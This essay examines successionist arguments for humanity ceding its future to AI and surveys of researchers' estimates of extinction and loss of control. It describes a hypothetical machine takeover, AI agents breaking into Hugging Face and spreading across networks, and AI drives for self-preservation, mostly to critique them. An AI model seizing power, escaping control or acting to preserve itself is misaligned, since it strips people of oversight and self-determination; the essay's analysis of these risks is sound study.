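Moravec called intelligent robots humanity's "mind children". In *Robot* (1999) he accepted that they could displace people fairly quickly, but he was less alarmed than most because he saw them as humanity's offspring. He thought people should give the robots every advantage and bow out when humans had nothing left to contribute. The comparison with parenthood explains why he could find this hopeful, but it fits less well with the free market he described elsewhere, in which robots bid up the price of food until people starve. Another difference is that parents die whatever their children do, while humanity could go on for a very long time.

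The most prominent living successionist is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) presented AI as an inevitable step in the universe's development and argued that people should therefore embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

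In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession, either to AI or to people augmented by it, is bound to happen. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

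The first step is doubtful because countries without a common government have still agreed to limit some weapons, and the last is doubtful because the most intelligent people seldom run countries. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen, not that people should welcome it. Few people conclude that they should welcome death because it is inevitable.

Sutton welcomes succession for separate reasons. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life and designed beings. He told Patel that living things replicate without understanding how they work, while designers understand what they make and can improve it deliberately. This describes today's AI poorly, because developers train their systems and cannot fully explain the resulting behaviour. Sutton also said that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them,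 or as strangers and be horrified, but if this is a choice, then people who choose horror are not making a mistake.

Patel replied that kinship would not be enough to justify handing over power, since the Nazis were human and nobody would hand power to a future generation of Nazis because they were family. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the world now, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. But a bad record is a reason for change only if the change is likely to be an improvement. NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* quotes Sutton calling the arrival of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good", but in the interview he acknowledged that succession could turn out badly.

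Daniel Faggella takes that possibility more seriously. He wants people to work out what would make a successor worthy before they build one, and on his podcast *The Trajectory* he asks researchers which posthuman minds "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". His standard is an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He thinks it would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and kinds of value. An AI that beat humanity in a contest for resources could fail this test, so Faggella can favour succession in principle and still oppose the present race to build powerful AI.

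Danaher makes a gentler case in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. Much of what people do seems worthwhile partly because they expect others to live after them. A cancer researcher who learned that humanity would end next year might see little point in continuing. Danaher argues that artificial offspring could provide this "collective afterlife", perhaps more securely than biological children can. This is a good reason to have such offspring if humanity is going to die out anyway, but it isn't a reason for humanity to die out.

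It is hard to say how many people hold successionist views. David A. Price calls the camp "cheerful apocalyptics" in a *Wall Street Journal* essay (described in Landymore, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*). Teslo heard such opinions after moving to San Francisco but does not think they are common (*Handing over humanity*, 2026). Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers thought he was endorsing replacement, though he did not say that humans should disappear (Torres, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, 2026).

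### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives the most careful argument that people should arrange their own extinction. It comes down to three premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives and make better use of the same resources.
2. If people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
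3. No special value in humanity, and no tie to it, outweighs this reason.

Shiller rules out killing anyone or forcing replacement on people who don't want it. Humanity could shrink from one generation to the next, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims only that stepping aside would be "the good and decent thing", and leaves open whether it would be wrong to refuse.

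For the first premise, Shiller points out that evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce rather than to live well. They age, fall ill, want things they cannot have and are cruel to one another. A designer could leave all this out. If some hardship makes life more meaningful, the designer could include the right amount, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had that amount. He doubts that medicine could improve people as much, because their bodies and brains did not evolve to be easy to repair.

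The premise holds only if designers can build the minds they want. Developers struggle to make AI systems reliably honest, let alone wise and happy. A system trained to be cheerful might learn only to sound cheerful, and its makers might not notice.

The claim about resources is also uncertain. One estimate is that an upload would need 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each drew 700 watts, the upload would use 14 megawatts. Solar panels on the land that feeds one person supply about 2,000 watts, so powering that one mind would take the land that feeds 7,000 people. A mind built from scratch might need far less, but nobody knows how much computing a rich inner life requires.

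The second premise is Shiller's main contribution. Suppose people today can either burn cheap fuel, leaving the people of 2200 with a wellbeing of 30 on some scale, or conserve it, leaving the people of 2200 with 60. The choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so in time the two policies lead to entirely different people. Those who score 30 cannot complain that burning the fuel made them worse off, because otherwise they would never have existed. Most people still think burning it is wrong. If so, they already believe it matters how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be.

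Shiller then argues that if it is wrong to lower the wellbeing of future generations for a small gain, there must also be a reason to raise it at a small sacrifice. Neither choice makes any particular future person better or worse off, so it is hard to distinguish harming future people from merely failing to help them. If we counted only the bad effects, we would also have to reject almost every large policy, because nearly all make some future lives worse.

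The conclusion is more extreme than it may look. Suppose the Earth can support either 1,000 humans with a wellbeing of 60 or 3,000 machines with a wellbeing of 90.

| Population | Total wellbeing | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 60,000 | 60 |
| 500 humans and 1,500 machines | 165,000 | 82.5 |
| 3,000 machines | 270,000 | 90 |

The mixed world is better than the human one, but it is worse than a world with only machines, whether we add up wellbeing or average it. This is true even though everyone in the mixed world is doing well. Shiller does not commit himself to either method, but anyone who does must justify keeping each remaining person over the machines who could have lived instead.

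One possible reply is that people owe future generations good enough lives, not the best lives possible. If "good enough" means 50, the fuel policy is wrong because it leaves people at 30, while a human future at 60 is fine. But this view would also let people today cut future wellbeing from 90 to 51 for some minor convenience, which seems selfish. Someone might accept that implication to avoid Shiller's conclusion, or instead hold that people have a duty to improve future lives but that it is too weak to require extinction.

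Shiller's reasoning would also apply to the successors. If a later design scored 120 and used no more resources, the machines at 90 would have the same reason to step aside, as would each later generation when a better design appeared. Shiller could accept this, but the "perpetual utopia" he hopes for would then be a series of populations, each replaced by a better one.

Another difficulty is that the argument treats the Earth as the only place to live. If artificial beings could settle the rest of the solar system, they could leave the Earth to humans and give up only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Humans would then deprive their successors of very little by staying, and Shiller's second premise applies only when stepping aside brings a great improvement. He concedes that a small number of humans might stay on for the sake of diversity, but the number would not have to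 be small if there were enough room elsewhere.

### Siding with one's own kind

Shiller compares attachment to humanity with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly made the same charge at Musk's birthday party in 2015. According to a *Business Insider* report quoted in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, also mentions the word in *Life 3.0* (2017). These are other people's accounts of a private quarrel, so they are a poor guide to exactly what Page believes.

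In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death, the philosopher Bernard Williams answered the charge that favouring humans is a prejudice like racism. He argued that the universe has no point of view, so nothing, including humanity, is important or unimportant to it. But humans matter to humans, and when someone is drowning, "that's a human being" is a perfectly good reason to help. Racists, by contrast, rarely offer skin colour alone as their reason. They make up false claims about intelligence or character to support their prejudice.

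Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who study humanity at length and conclude that the world would be better without it. A person who had accepted the ideal of impartiality might feel obliged to help them. Williams thought the right question to ask this person was "Which side are you on?"

His argument is a serious problem for Sutton, who asks people to look at AI from the point of view of the universe. It is less effective against Shiller, who does not need that viewpoint and can say that the happiness of artificial beings would matter to them, just as human happiness matters to humans. Loyalty can also justify a good deal, but it has limits. People also say "Which side are you on?" to a soldier who refuses to take part in a massacre.

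Family loyalty has similar limits. A mother may spend her savings on her own child even when the money would do more good for strangers, but she may not kill a stranger's child to get her own into a better school. By analogy, partiality toward humans would allow people to keep the Earth and decline to build successors, but not to abuse artificial beings that already existed and could suffer. Sutton also says, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

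The forum post *It's OK to be biased towards humans* applies the idea of partiality to artists whose work AI imitates. It suggests that they would probably not accept being replaced even if the systems learned just as people do and broke no copyright law. If so, arguing over how human-like the machines are does not address the artists' objection to losing their place to something else.

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel offers a different defence in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. He takes it as a basic moral principle that the future should remain recognisably human, because the further a civilisation departs from that, the less able people are to judge it. Murder, for instance, may mean very little to a mind that can copy itself without limit. This difficulty is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that such minds would live better or worse than people do.

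### Brilliant successors that feel nothing

In one hypothetical future, humans are gone and machines have settled the galaxy. The machines have cured every human disease, and they prove beautiful theorems, build cities around distant stars and write symphonies, but none of them has ever felt anything. Bostrom described a similar world in *Superintelligence* as a Disneyland with no children.

Sutton's four stages give no reason to object to this world, since he defines the last stage by design and intelligence. Shiller would have to call it a catastrophe, because he wants successors that enjoy their lives, and these cannot enjoy anything. They would also fail Faggella's test. Someone who thinks knowledge is valuable in itself could still see some good in the theorems, but it is hard to believe that they could make up for the loss of everyone who might have read them.

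Scott Alexander worries about losing more than consciousness. He would accept AIs as successors more readily if they were clearly separate individuals, but he doubts that many copies of one model working together would be more like a nation than a hive mind. Science would probably survive, since even a machine built to make paperclips would need physics, but art might not. If people make art largely to show off to one another, and enjoy music because of an accident of how their brains developed, machines built for a particular goal might have no use for either. An essay hosted by the Slovenian arts association Ljudmila discusses whether superintelligent machines could find art worth making by their own standards. This is possible, but anyone who hopes for it has to explain why it would happen.

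No one could tell from outside whether these machines felt anything. They would have learned from human writing, so they might describe the joy of a sunrise movingly whether or not they felt it. Alexander notes that consciousness in people seems closely linked to brain waves, which current AI systems lack. But nobody knows whether brain waves are necessary, or whether any system that processes information well enough is conscious. Shiller does not try to prove that artificial minds would be conscious, and he calls it "very reasonable" to think that people could never know.

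This ignorance undermines a confident case for replacement. If the machines that replaced us felt nothing, no one would be left to regret the mistake. Suppose humanity's future is worth 1 unit, a conscious machine civilisation would be worth 10, and an unconscious one would be worth nothing. If there is an even chance that the machines are conscious, replacing humanity now is worth 5 units on average. Waiting until scientists can tell, and replacing humanity only if the machines are conscious, is worth 5.5 on average, so waiting is better unless the delay would destroy more than about 9% of that value.

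However, the same figures do not support the view that machines can never matter. If scientists never find a reliable test for consciousness, waiting gains nothing, and replacement is the better bet whenever the chance that the machines are conscious exceeds 10%. A person can sensibly refuse to risk everything that is certainly valuable for something that may be worthless, but that refusal is not evidence that the machines feel nothing.

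Confidently denying that AI systems are conscious could also lead to great cruelty. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) discusses the possibility that AI systems will soon be sentient and that their interests, at least when added together, could outweigh human ones. If people went on treating such systems as tools, they might cause suffering on an enormous scale. Not building systems whose consciousness is in serious doubt would avoid both mistakes, although companies that want to sell them have little reason to hold back.

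### Happy successors that seized power

Now suppose that the successors are certainly conscious, and are happy, generous and fond of music. They took over by disabling every army in a single night, and some soldiers died. The remaining humans live in comfort on a reserve, but they are forbidden to leave and may have only a few children. Three centuries later no humans remain, and a trillion machines lead wonderful lives.

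This world is better than ours if judged only by how well its inhabitants live, but Shiller would still condemn the way it came about. Scott Alexander makes a similar point with a story about an alien fleet that plans to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens may be conscious individuals with hopes of their own, but he thinks people should fight them anyway, and he suspects that even Page would agree. Nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Alexander thinks beings willing to kill for land are less superior than they believe, and that basic rights to life, liberty and property are enough to decide the question.

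That last remark casts doubt on whether the successors in the story could be as kind as described. Perhaps they were kind only to one another, as many conquerors have been. Or they may have cared about people's welfare but not their freedom, seeing themselves as parents taking matches away from a child. Either way, anyone who later disagreed with them would have reason to fear them.

The crime of a machine takeover would not make the lives of the machines' descendants worthless. Many people today live on land that their ancestors took by force, and their happiness still counts. A machine created 300 years after the takeover would have done nothing wrong. So the takeover could be a terrible injustice even if it led to a better world, and people would be entitled to resist it even if they knew this in advance.

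If replacement would be bad because it was forced on people, their consent might solve the problem. Sutton told Patel that "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people". But he also thinks succession is inevitable, and people cannot meaningfully consent to something they have no power to refuse.

It is also unclear whose consent would be enough. A majority might vote to end humanity, but the vote could hardly bind a couple who wanted children. People also cannot consent on behalf of those born later, which matters a great deal if the decision is irreversible. Even the milder "handover", in which people survive but let AI direct civilisation, has this problem. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who considered a handover the only option left once superintelligence exists, and she asks where most of humanity is supposed to have agreed to it.

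The question caused a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who said some Anthropic employees expected people to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, and often thought people should do so. Supporters compared this with self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said people should not accept a handover of society.

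Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports his view that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He had earlier said that people would want to turn some safety-critical decisions over to AI. The two positions are compatible if voters can take those decisions back. A city that lets machines drive its buses can return to human drivers after a bad year, but a civilisation that has handed over its government, army and power stations may not be able to regain control of them.

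Shiller's slow decline in numbers would be easier to reverse. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would dwindle to none in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. No one would have forced them, but each couple would have decided only about their own family, so no one would have agreed to the extinction. For most of that time, people could still recover by having more children, if they had kept enough land to raise them on and the machines let them use it.

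## How seriously researchers take loss of control

Nobody can measure how likely machines are to replace us, so the usual evidence is what AI researchers say when asked. Researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or something similar, but leading figures in AI safety, answering a slightly different question, gave a median of 25%. When researchers could name any worry they liked, only about 3% chose a threat to humanity's existence.

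### Asking for a probability

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research. They asked 1,321 of them how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

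The mean is so much higher than the median because some answers were very large. If ten people answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%. Saying that researchers think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe is misleading, because some of them answered 0% and others 100%.

Another 661 people estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% on the general question. This is odd, because an outcome with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same outcome with any cause. But different people answered the two questions, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance was similar, at 47% on the general question and 51% on the one about control. That small difference was enough to double the median, probably because most people answer in round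 numbers.

When asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68% of the same researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Taking actions to gain power, a central step in the argument for AI takeover, was the only one of eleven traits that the median researcher thought some leading AI systems were less likely than not to have by 2043.

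### Asking for the biggest worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London thought that surveys of this kind hide how varied researchers' opinions are. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Only 3% gave priority to existential risk.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by team member Karanam, describes sorting 3,718 of the answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, but Karanam counted alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Some answers belonged to more than one category, so the three together account for at most 8.4%, which is still a small minority but more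 than existential risk alone.

The answers support Karanam's conclusion that most researchers are not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios, but they do not show that researchers think the risk is negligible. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name fake news as their biggest worry because they regard a flood of it as certain. It would also be a mistake to treat the 5% as a sign of deep anxiety, since people usually give a number when asked for one, even if they have hardly thought about the question.

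### People who study the risk

In February 2026, before a private meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, 59 attendees gave estimates they were willing to share of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, so the 25% is not an estimate of the risk from AI alone.

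Some of the 59 also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and not necessarily bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still strongly influenced it. A single percentage combines these possibilities, which Bales separates.

A high figure from this group is unsurprising, because people who think the danger is tiny seldom make a career of reducing it. People who choose to attend a talk on the subject can be even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that used a question adapted from Grace and colleagues. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. The paper attributes the difference from Grace and colleagues' results partly to who attended, and partly to changes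 in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, have been much less worried. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, 88 of them gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%.

More recent forecasts estimate the risk separately for slower and faster AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI were still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

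| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers | October 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| 59 leading figures in AI safety | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
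| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% or 10%, depending on AI progress |

The last row measures something different from disempowerment. It could include a pandemic that terrorists designed with AI, even if people kept control of every machine, but would exclude a bloodless takeover or the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, so superforecasters were the most worried group on this question.

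### Two pictures of AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. Respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two groups. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and that people could always turn off. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

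Academics and safety researchers disagreed sharply about whether people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers averaged 1.29. The survey included at most ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, so the exact gap means little. Respondents agreed more about what to do, with 77% of them saying that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought those risks were generally overstated.

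In Field's survey, the least worried respondents also knew the least about the arguments. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field suggests that explaining such ideas clearly would be a good start. This may help, but worry could also lead to knowledge, because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. Sceptics, in turn, attribute worry to a lack of understanding. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of researchers thought that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

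Researchers' views also vary with where they work. In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, because AI systems that improve AI could set off the kind of explosion Good described. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Company staff see unreleased systems and may know more, but they also have careers, and often shares, that depend on AI becoming very powerful.

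*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who attended a safety event that October, gives a historical reason for the difference. AI researchers had earned a bad reputation by promising too much, and funding and interest collapsed in periods known as "AI winters". Researchers responded by valuing rigorous results over predictions. The paper adds that this caution is now a weaker reason for doubt, because it is hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI will not do soon. The 42% of respondents in Field's survey who agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about therefore have reason to reconsider.

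### How much weight the numbers can bear

Critics of the 2023 survey argued that its questions encouraged alarm. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the questions and declined to take part. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would surpass people at every task, which not every researcher expects. He would rather fund careful studies of each risk than collect guesses. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. He thinks such vague scenarios distract from harm that AI is already doing.

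Other critics questioned who ran the survey and who answered it. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her own invitation, as she usually does when strangers email her asking for extra work, and suspected that the people who replied were more junior or more eager to be heard.

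Only 15% of the invited researchers took the survey. If half of them put the risk at 5% or more, that is just 7.5% of everyone invited, and the rest could in principle all think the danger absurd. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the survey as being about the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Participants were paid, and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. The strongest reason is that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very intelligent machines, hardly any of whom could have taken part to spread a warning, also gave a median of 5%.

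Dietterich shows that some people do refuse because of their opinions. AI Impacts guesses, from a tiny informal poll, that this might explain a tenth of the refusals, or 8.5% of everyone invited. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 58% of participants gave a probability of at least 5%. If everyone who refused because of their opinions had answered below 5%, and the other nonrespondents had answered like the participants, that share would have been about 53% and the median would still have been 5%. The median would have fallen below 5% only if such refusals were much more common than AI Impacts guesses.

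On the same page, AI Impacts criticises the University College London survey, which had a response rate of 4% and seems to have excluded a fifth of the completed forms. AI Impacts is defending its own work against a rival's, but a lower response rate does leave more room for bias. It is hard to say in which direction the results would be biased.

Wording is a more serious problem than non-response. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. The effect can be far bigger for small probabilities. The 2022 study also asked members of the public about existential risk from AI, and giving them examples of unlikely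 events, such as death by lightning, made their answers almost a million times lower.

AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the risk is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a good answer to the suggestion that researchers expressed themselves badly, but it does not show that they had a stable belief to express. Those who had thought a great deal about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This suggests that reflection does not make the worry go away, though people who worry are also more likely to keep thinking about it.

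Researchers have also misjudged matters much closer to their own work. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. By the summer of 2026 AI had solved such problems, and Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI employee, cited "frontier math breakthroughs" in a comment on the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Experts who can get the order of two achievements so wrong cannot estimate the chance of extinction to within a few percentage points. The surveys can still disprove the claim that nobody who understands AI takes the danger seriously, which is the more modest case Grace herself makes for them.

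They are even less informative about disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction and how much to people surviving without power. Some participants wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

### What language models answer

In November 2026, Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* posed the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Loss of control over AI ranked as the most likely cause in 88% of answers, ahead of competition between companies or countries, accidents within organisations, and deliberate misuse.

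The models' agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks, because they learned from overlapping text that probably included the survey itself, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating something like an average of what people have written, adjusted by their safety training, which would make their answers closer to a single source than to 241 independent ones.

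More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as simple repetition. The higher estimates might come from a better understanding of what AI can do, or just from training on more writing by worried people. Newer models did not give higher estimates, which is some evidence against the idea that estimates rise as models improve. Kauk also used only one English prompt, and we have already seen that a small change in format can alter the values a model appears to hold. The danger is that people who ask a chatbot about the risk will hear a confident consensus that human experts have never reached.

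### Whether to slow down

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. Only 5% chose much slower progress.

Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). Comparing the two surveys does not establish a trend, because someone may want frontier AI to slow down while welcoming faster progress in medical AI. A majority for "slowing or stopping" can also include both people who want a few extra months of testing and people who want a permanent ban.

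Staff at the companies building these systems have asked for something more limited. *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, warns that automated AI research could push progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, in case they become necessary, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it. A later version of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

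According to the letter, the signatories' own companies carry on because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Vinge made the same argument about competition, and now the competitors are making it themselves. The letter commits no company to anything, so signing requires little of them, but their signatures make it difficult to dismiss fear of losing control as something only outsiders feel. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later left to start his own company, added that the effort must be international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

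Some people think a real slowdown would be worse than the danger from AI. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) describes a public discussion that November in which Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training frontier models. Max Hodak, who runs a brain implant company, replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". His objection applies even if AI is dangerous, because if enforcing a ban gave a few governments the power to watch every computer, people could lose their freedom to those governments instead of to machines.

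### Warnings from inside the companies

The idea that AI might kill everyone reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) connected his resignation to growing alarm within the industry. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", and his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

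Hubinger's estimate is not unusual among prominent figures. According to Axios, Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, though that phrase could cover many outcomes short of extinction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his own estimate of at least 10% "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment, and said most people could then die.

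Many readers suspected that Anthropic was using fear to advertise the power of its products shortly before selling shares to the public. Companies do have an incentive to do this, but it poorly explains why Coxon gave up his job and attacked his employer, and Hinton and others had been giving similar warnings for years. A stronger reason to treat a 10% estimate from inside a laboratory with caution is that, as Axios observes, such a number is often shorthand for enormous uncertainty. It isn't calculated from past disasters, as an airline's accident rate is, but being deeply uncertain whether a machine will kill everyone is still not a reason to switch it on.

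"Loss of control" also covers less extreme events. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, described agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as calling a real loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". Such agents could be very hard to remove, as some computer viruses are, without being able to overthrow a government, so Ball's warning could come true even if Hubinger's does not.

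### An assessment for governments

Governments that attended a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a regular review of the science, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts guided the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Dietterich and Hinton were senior advisers. The report does not necessarily represent any adviser's views, but it is much closer than a survey to the careful analysis Dietterich had called for.

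Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control, like unreliability, as a kind of malfunction. They discuss risks to human autonomy separately, alongside effects on jobs, as a risk to society as a whole. They make no policy recommendations, but describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

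The speed of change makes the dilemma worse. The document, published in February, stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December, agents were often completing tasks that take a person a day. If a government waited a year for a thorough assessment, the assessment would cover systems that companies had already replaced.

### LeCun and other dissenters

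The most prominent dissenter is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. Field lists him among those who put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%.

LeCun's central argument is that people wrongly associate intelligence with a desire to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this case in "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 essay for Scientific American. They argued that humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals that competed for status and mates. Machines did not evolve this way, so they would have it only if someone built it in. This is a good reply to the idea that a clever machine must be ambitious, but a weaker one to instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on any instinct for status.

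He has also argued that language models do not properly understand the physical world and cannot plan well enough to lead to human-level intelligence. The progress of AI agents since then counts against confident claims about what such models will never do. But if he is right that very capable AI will need a different design, nobody yet knows how such a system will behave, and experiments on today's models may provide little evidence either way.

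LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines, by building working systems and correcting their faults. Nobody proved jet engines safe before inventing them. The comparison works as long as people can learn from each failure, as they have been able to after every AI incident so far. Hubinger and Christiano fear a failure after which people could no longer make corrections. Much of their disagreement with LeCun is therefore about whether serious but survivable failures would come before that one, and whether companies would stop to fix the cause.

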